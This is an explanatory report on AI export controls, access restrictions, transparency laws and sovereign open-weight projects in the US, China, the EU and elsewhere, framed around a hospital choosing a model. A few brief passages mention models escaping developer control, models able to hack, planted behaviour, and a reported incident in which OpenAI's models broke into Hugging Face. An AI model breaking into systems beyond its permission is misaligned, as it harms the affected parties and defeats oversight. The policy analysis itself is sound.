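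The draft's effect on users is a little perverse, because it imposes nothing on API access, where the hospital can verify the least about the model. Most of the burden falls on private installations, which would at least let the hospital control where its notes go and when the model changes.

The distinction makes more sense from the government's side, because a supplier can still monitor the users of an API. But it only partly addresses the ministry's stated worry about malicious code, because a criminal can use an API to write some before the supplier notices. The draft is better suited to keeping technology in China than to preventing its misuse.

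### Would large open releases need permission?

A claim spread on social media that Chinese developers would need permission to release any model with more than 2 trillion weights or more than 10^26 training operations. The main text of Announcement No. 48 contains neither number. It refers to an annex for the technical scope and excludes from the controls any technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers.

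The numbers do appear in Chinese accounts of the draft. Caixin reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights, but exempts past open releases and makes future ones eligible for automatic licences. 玉渊谭天 lists three indicators: more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion weights, and an ability that ranks in the world's top ten.

The claim is therefore partly right. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to publish a restricted model, but the ministry promises to grant licences for open-source technology automatically and almost immediately on application. For open releases, the requirement would be much closer to a notification than to the review and possible refusal that the term "export restriction" suggests.

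It matters a good deal whether a model has to meet one of the three indicators or all of them. By the same rule as for fine-tuning, about six operations per token for each weight in use,

tokens needed = 10^26 ÷ (6 × weights used per token)

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 160 trillion |
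| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 175 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 617 trillion |

Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on that many tokens would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the computation threshold. This is a rough estimate, since reinforcement learning adds more. The largest open Chinese models clearly exceed the threshold for weights but may well fall short of the one for computation. The draft covers them if meeting one indicator is enough, but it may cover no current open model if all three are required.

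A developer could also design a model to stay below the size threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.7 trillion weights, is already 15% under it. The ranking is harder to plan for, because a model's place depends on what everyone else releases and on who does the ranking. The hospital's best candidate, Qwen3.8-27B, is safe on either reading because it is small and its weights are already public.

### Registration and the first releases under it

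The licensing rules are a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. According to MOFCOM, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign party take over the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October.

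The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the approximate revenue. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. The form suits a sale to a named customer better than an open release, which licenses the technology free to millions of strangers in unknown countries. The announcement describes no approval step, so the ministry learns what is leaving the country but its consent is not required.

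By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, according to 玉渊谭天. The account belongs to a state broadcaster, which has an interest in presenting the process as easy, but a later release by Moonshot supports its basic point. On 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 40% above the proposed limit on weights.

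Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. If the ministries take as long as they did with an earlier revision, the final AI rules would arrive in about April 2027. They published a draft of that revision, on battery technology, on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The change appears in the July 2025 catalogue, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

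The final version could still differ from the October draft. The lawyers Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, who took part in the discussions beforehand, told 玉渊谭天 that the AI entries had changed over several months as the industry developed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions. They now want clearer instructions on how to comply. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed a stricter measure than the draft with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai: limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

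### What Beijing wants

In August, two months before the draft, Webster argued that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had encouraged "open source and openness" and then called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster pointed to the second part, while many observers had taken the first as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster expected officials to curb releases only when the risks they couldn't reduce by other means outweighed the economic and reputational benefits.

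He considered what might push officials to act. He doubted they would fear dissidents armed with open models, because people in China go online under their real identities and heavy surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks on China worried him more, though a dangerous attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. If someone used a model to help create a pathogen, officials might stop open releases, or might only require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

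The October draft fits this account well. It keeps open release legal and easy while giving officials advance notice and a licensing system they could tighten. Requiring licenses but promising automatic approval suggests that the government hasn't decided whether to keep allowing open releases.

When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind an earlier Claude, which weakens one part of Webster's argument. He suggested that officials could wait because Chinese models trailed American ones by about six months, so any new danger would probably appear in America first. A two-month gap leaves little time to notice an American incident, understand it and stop a Chinese release.

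Webster also asked whether Beijing would tolerate an open release as capable as Claude Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now such a release, at least for hacking, since it matched Mythos 5 in British tests. This doesn't show that officials accepted the risk, because the British results appeared a month after the release and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what officials had learned before the release.

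The commerce ministry says the draft isn't aimed at any country. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the draft with American policy, which it accuses of sorting countries into camps. The ministry weakens that contrast by promising easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. A hospital's chance of getting a restricted model installed could therefore depend partly on whether its country has joined the organization.

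### Early access and the June withdrawal

American policy officially favours open weights. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish their weights, but called for a supportive environment, including cheaper computing for universities and start-ups and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. It also called for evaluations of Chinese models, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since carried out. The plan sets priorities for federal agencies and gives users no right to any model's weights.

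A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government has nevertheless created a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so customers couldn't tell what testing a model had gone through or whether the testing had delayed its release.

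The Commerce Department's action on 12 June strengthened Lawfare's case. According to Shenzhen's weekly trade bulletin, the department barred foreign parties from using two Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the department acted because the models could hack. Access returned on 1 July after the department revoked the controls. Webster, who calls the effort "somewhat confused", notes that Anthropic had already reduced the abilities of the public version.

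For a hospital that used one of these models, the 19-day interruption would have affected 1,900 letters. The hospital could have switched to an older Claude model within hours, but unless it had prepared for this, it wouldn't have tested that model on its own patients' notes. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented the interruption, because a supplier can't promise to disobey its government.

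The legal basis for such controls is broad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers technology with both civilian and military uses, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) applies it to commercial AI. American export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A supplier that doesn't know its customers' nationalities therefore has difficulty complying with an order against foreign users, and Americans can lose access too.

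Open weights are harder to control under the same law because it generally excludes technology that someone has already published for anyone to use. Cremean sees the open-source nature of much AI software as a complication for regulators. The Biden administration recognised this in January 2025, when its Framework for AI Diffusion proposed to control the export of weights trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, before companies had to comply.

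China's draft and the abandoned American framework both focus on weights that cross a border, but the June action stopped people from using models whose weights had stayed with Anthropic and its partners. A government that wants to keep a technology at home can reasonably let foreigners use it through a hosted service, but if it fears hackers, it may want to block that access too, which also cuts off honest customers.

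### Chinese models in American government

Many American officials can't use DeepSeek's application at work. Texas and New York, for example, banned it from government devices in early 2025. The bans apply to a service that sends data to a Chinese company, and that poses a different risk from running downloaded weights on an American computer.

Two broader proposals in Congress, H.R. 10670 and section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill, would limit the government's use of Chinese models and models derived from them. Both were still proposals in December 2026. Under them, a private hospital could continue to use Qwen3.8-27B, but a federal hospital for veterans might not be able to. A private hospital that did work for the government would have to check the final text to see whether the limits applied to it.

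Whoever applies such a rule has to decide what counts as a derived model. Perplexity's R1 1776, a retrained DeepSeek-R1, clearly counts. So does NVIDIA's compressed version of GLM-5.2, although compression adds nothing to what the model learned. An American model trained partly on a Chinese model's answers is a less clear case. It may contain none of the Chinese model's weights, but it could have picked up some of that model's tendencies, including political ones.

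Enforcement would be easiest for open models, because anyone with both sets of weights can check whether one model was built from the other. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay very close to the original's, while the weights of separately trained models don't match. If a company sells a closed service built on renamed Chinese weights, its customers have only weaker evidence, such as a similar writing style or the same way of splitting words into tokens. The government would have to rely on the supplier's declaration or demand to inspect the weights.

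A ban would reduce the risk of planted behaviour but wouldn't show that the permitted models are free of it. It could also force an agency that needed to run a model entirely on its own machines to use a permitted one, such as Amazon's Ergo, even if Kimi K3.1 Pro had done better in the agency's tests.

### What California and New York make developers publish

Two Californian laws have applied since 1 January 2026. One of them, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new model, they must publish the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers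 may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security.

These reports would give the hospital useful basic facts, but little about wrong doses. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that made one dangerous drug error in every thousand letters could harm more people than that over a few years without meeting this definition.

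California's other law, AB 2013, is closer to what the hospital needs. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, whether they used synthetic data, and when they collected the data. The collection dates could show that the data predates a guideline issued last spring, but not whether the model's answers follow an older guideline when the data also includes a newer one.

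New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. These reports go to officials, so a hospital may hear about an incident much later or never.

Neither state requires anyone to publish weights or raw reasoning traces. A developer can also make a strong model without coming under SB 53, because the law's limit is 10^26 operations. By the same estimate as before, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be well below that limit if it were trained on 36 trillion tokens.

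### Which government can do what

The hospital's exposure depends on both its own location and its supplier's. The table describes the case where each government uses its powers fully, which neither has done so far.

| What the hospital uses | What Beijing could do | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| An American model through its developer's API | Block it inside China | Make the developer withdraw it |
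| A Chinese model on a service in China | Make the supplier change or close it | Restrict its use in the United States |
| Chinese weights on an American host | Little directly | Make the host stop |
| The next Chinese weights | Refuse or delay their release | Restrict their use in the United States |
| The next American weights | Block download sites inside China | Try to control them before publication |
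| Weights on the hospital's own disk | Forbid their use inside China | Forbid their use inside the United States |

A hospital in Ohio has the widest choice in December 2026. It can rent Claude, and unless it does federal work it can also download Kimi. The US government could restrict both. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Existing customers could keep their copies, but they lost the updates that antivirus software depends on. A similar ban would affect downloaded weights much less, because a model doesn't need updates to keep working.

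A hospital in Shanghai has fewer foreign services to lose, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It can run an American model such as Ergo internally, though it may need to download it from a Chinese mirror because China blocks Hugging Face. Beijing's draft export rules wouldn't restrict the hospital's use of Chinese models. The service rules would matter once it offered a model to its patients.

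A hospital in Nairobi is affected by decisions of both the US and Chinese governments, though it has no vote in either country. The US government can cut off access to Claude, as it did in June, and the Chinese government can shut down a service in China or stop the next open release. Renting Chinese weights from an American host still leaves the hospital exposed to both, because the host must follow American orders and the next version depends on Chinese ones. A host in a third country avoids some of this exposure, provided it can keep buying graphics cards.

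Neither government can recall weights that people have downloaded, and neither can the developer. A government can stop a service by giving its operator an order, but thousands of people in many countries may hold copies of a published model. A government can make those copies illegal on its own territory and remove them from the websites it controls, but copies in other countries will still work.

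The hospital can cheaply save a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro now, with its licence and checksum, because the model fits on one ordinary disk. It can do this even if it can't afford the graphics cards to run the model today. If China later refuses to release a successor, the hospital will still have the current model, though not a newer one. For the copy to be useful in an emergency, the hospital also has to test the model beforehand and find a host whose government is unlikely to cause the emergency.

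## Rules and public models in Europe and other countries

Europe has no model to match Claude or Kimi, but developers don't want to lose its market. The European Union used this influence in its AI Act of 2024, which requires developers, including those based abroad, to disclose information about the models they offer there. Other governments have focused on getting their own model, either by adapting one that others have published or by paying to train a new one.

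### What developers must disclose in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build with them. If the hospital were in the EU, its letter-writing software would be a system, and the Claude or Qwen model inside it would be a general-purpose model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses 10^23 training operations as a rough threshold for general-purpose models. A model with 27 billion weights passes that threshold after training on about 600 billion tokens, so every model the hospital is considering almost certainly qualifies as general-purpose.

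Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They must also give firms that build systems on the model the information listed in an annex to the AI Act, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of weights, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may protect trade secrets, so their description of the data could be quite vague. Officials can request a longer file that also covers design choices and computation, but customers have no right to see it.

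Anyone can read the summary of training content. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from them (fewer for small companies). The hospital could check whether the publisher of its dosing guidelines is on the list. But it couldn't tell which edition the developer had collected, so the summary wouldn't show whether the model had learned a withdrawn dose.

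The hospital's own rights depend on who builds the software. If its programmers build the system around an API or downloaded weights, the hospital probably counts as a "downstream provider", which is entitled to the documentation and can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if the developer withholds it. If the hospital buys finished software, the software company has these rights instead. The Commission's public form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes complaints about model developers' duties, so the hospital's contract should require the software company to pass on what it learns about the model.

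### The exemption for open models

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation for officials or for firms that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model.

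The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this strictly, rejecting licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. Apache 2.0 and MIT easily pass this test. The Kimi K3 licence probably fails it, because it requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. That would help the hospital, since Moonshot would have to give it documentation that Alibaba doesn't have to provide for Qwen3.8-27B.

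A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate used earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass that threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025. Qwen3.8-27B would pass it only after 62 trillion, so it is probably below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce severe dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents.

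Some developers avoid these duties by excluding the EU from their licences, as Meta did for Llama 4. According to the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a system for the EU market takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that ignored the exclusion would breach the licence and might also have to summarise training data it had never seen.

### When fine-tuning brings duties

The European Commission says that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Its guidelines set the limit at a third of the computation used to train the original. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. The hospital's fine-tuning on 2,000 old letters would take 6.4 × 10^18, about 300,000 times less. If the hospital didn't know how much computation the original training used, the limit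 would be a third of the 10^23 threshold, still about 5,000 times more than the fine-tuning would take.

A company that did exceed the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the data it added. The hospital can therefore fine-tune freely under the model rules. Systems have separate rules. Software that drafts letters for a doctor to check is probably not "high-risk", but software that ranks patients for scarce appointments might be, and a patient could then ask the hospital to explain the ranking.

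### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce them from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

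On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to developers that had neither joined voluntary talks nor published a training summary.

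In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), which is small for this work. A complaint that a supplier's documentation is too vague will probably have to wait behind cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

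A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists one addition, a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect this month. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for AI systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named their point of contact, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

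### What the hospital can demand

The table assumes that the hospital builds its own software and that Qwen3.8-27B qualifies for the open-source exemption.

| What the hospital wants | From a closed supplier | From Alibaba, for Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the model's uses, limits and data sources | Yes, except trade secrets | Only what Alibaba must publish about the model's architecture and use |
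| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | No | Already public |
| Raw reasoning traces | No | No need, its own machine produces them |
| Notice before a version disappears | Only under the contract | No need, it keeps a copy |
| The training data itself | No | No |
| The rate of errors in discharge letters | No | No |

The Act thus helps the hospital most where it can examine the least itself. Neither supplier has to provide the information in the last two rows, which matters most for patients. The hospital can measure the error rate on its own past patient stays, but it would get the training data only with a fully open model.

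European privacy law may affect the choice more than the AI Act does. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent users' data to China, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian data. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that these measures, like the American bans on the app, don't affect downloaded weights. A German hospital could therefore run DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, but it would be unwise to enter patients' notes into the app.

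### Countries that build on someone else's model

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which Chavez helped compile for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. As of January 2026, the index listed 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. The projects that adapted existing models used Meta's Llama 14 times, Mistral's models 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times and Alibaba's Qwen 5 times.

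SEA-LION is Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025, the national programme AI Singapore released a version made by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 100 billion tokens of regional text. Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, so Singapore contributed roughly 0.3% of the total. Users can download, test and fine-tune the new model, but they can't inspect Alibaba's training data. The model may also have kept some of Qwen's political restrictions. Singapore limits its dependence on Alibaba by offering another version built on Gemma.

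Malaysia's plans for DeepSeek are less clear. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national system that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's AI chips. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the government described the project as private. Users of such a system could examine the same DeepSeek weights as anyone else, but a hospital that relied on it would depend on China for both the chips and the next model. American officials had also just warned that using Huawei's chips could violate US export rules.

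The United Arab Emirates has built reasoning models on both foreign and domestic base models. K2-Think, released in September 2025, was built on Qwen 2.5. Four months later, a university in Abu Dhabi released a successor based on its own fully open model, which lets users examine the training data as well as the weights. The country still needs American permission to buy the most advanced American chips.

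### Countries that train their own

Switzerland's Apertus gives users the most to inspect. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 and 70 billion weights, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. A Swiss hospital could search that data for a withdrawn dosing guideline, and a university could repeat the training without that guideline. Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $9 million at the speed and rental price assumed earlier. Even a small country can afford that. But the supercomputer uses NVIDIA chips, and Apertus is much weaker than the leading Chinese open models.

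South Korea has been the strictest about independence. In 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for public support, on condition that they developed their models themselves. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model's image-processing component used weights from Qwen. The remaining teams have published weights that users can run and alter, but not all of their training data. They train on NVIDIA chips, but South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need, which gives the country some bargaining power.

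India subsidises graphics cards for its developers and funds BharatGen, a group that trains models for Indian languages from scratch and publishes the weights. A hospital in Mumbai could fine-tune one of these models on its own letters. India still buys the chips abroad, and the programme is unlikely to produce a rival to Kimi soon.

France relies mainly on a private company, Mistral, which publishes some models and keeps others closed. Users of the published models can examine and change the weights but can't examine the training data, and customers of the closed ones have about the same access as Claude's customers. CFG, a Brussels think tank, says in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Mistral is 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems and that its models cost more per token. Chavez found no new government project based on Mistral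 after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, as European governments turned to training models from scratch. A French hospital using Mistral would at least be under the same government and courts as its supplier, but Mistral can still change its release policy, and it too buys its chips from NVIDIA.

### Do open weights bring national control?

The American order that made two Claude models unavailable in June 2026 convinced many governments that they needed an alternative. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held five days after the order, people abroad worried less about the models' dangers than about the US government having a "kill switch". Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen.

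The case for open weights is that any country holding a copy of a model owns that copy. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares this to buying instead of renting, and notes that three suppliers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which makes open-weight models, but the basic point is sound, because neither the Chinese nor the American government could have switched off Rio's copy in June.

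CFG objects that the uncritical adoption of Chinese weights "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Lawfare made a similar argument in September, comparing open models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia came to rely on the network, and it took years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power. Emily Weinstein, a former US Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), fears that poorer countries will come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that comes with the models.

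The comparison with telephone networks fits the infrastructure much better than the weights. A telephone network needs spare parts and repairs from someone who knows the equipment, while a stored model needs neither and runs on chips from several makers. The comparison would apply to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur that used DeepSeek on a Huawei system with Huawei's software, but a hospital in Lyon that ran Qwen on its own NVIDIA card would depend on Alibaba only for new versions.

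That next version may never be released. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review stronger ones and keep the most sensitive within the country. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from the country's long support for open-weight models. The supply of American open-weight models is no more secure, since Meta, whose Llama was the most popular base in the CNAS index, now keeps its best models closed.

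How much it matters that a country's models are falling behind depends on what it uses them for. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models. If developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models today, a country relying on a saved copy of it would be about 15 months behind by the following December. Its hospitals could still draft letters just as well, but its cyber defenders could be in serious trouble because attackers might have newer models. The Stanford memo says that many governments haven't worked out which of their uses need the best models and which only need "good enough" ones.

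Open weights give a country firm control over the models it already has, but little over future releases. It can reduce this dependence by making it easy to switch to another base model. Singapore can use its regional text to adapt Gemma if Qwen stops releasing open weights, and the United Arab Emirates replaced a Chinese base model with its own within months. A country that kept only the finished model, without the data, the tests and the people who built it, would have to start again.

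Some countries may prefer better terms for closed models. CNAS (2026) recommends that the US support technical protections such as confidential computing, which uses the secure hardware described earlier to hide a government's data from the cloud company. This addresses the fear of spying, but a supplier can still obey an order to cut off the service. The Stanford memo suggests that countries could deter a cut-off by controlling something the other side needs, such as critical minerals or cheap energy, though such a threat might work only once before suppliers looked for other sources.

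Countries with little bargaining power could pool their purchases. The memo describes a possible "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which would need a group of middle-sized powers to do this and agree on common standards. Such a group would struggle to hold together, according to the memo, and Washington might offer its members separate deals to break it up. CFG thinks the EU could start by using its own public purchasing, about €2 trillion a year, to favour European open-weight developers where local control matters. It doesn't want governments to require open models where closed ones are clearly better. A hospital, for example, would test Mistral or Apertus on the same past patient stays as Claude and Qwen, and choose the European model only if its letters were good enough.
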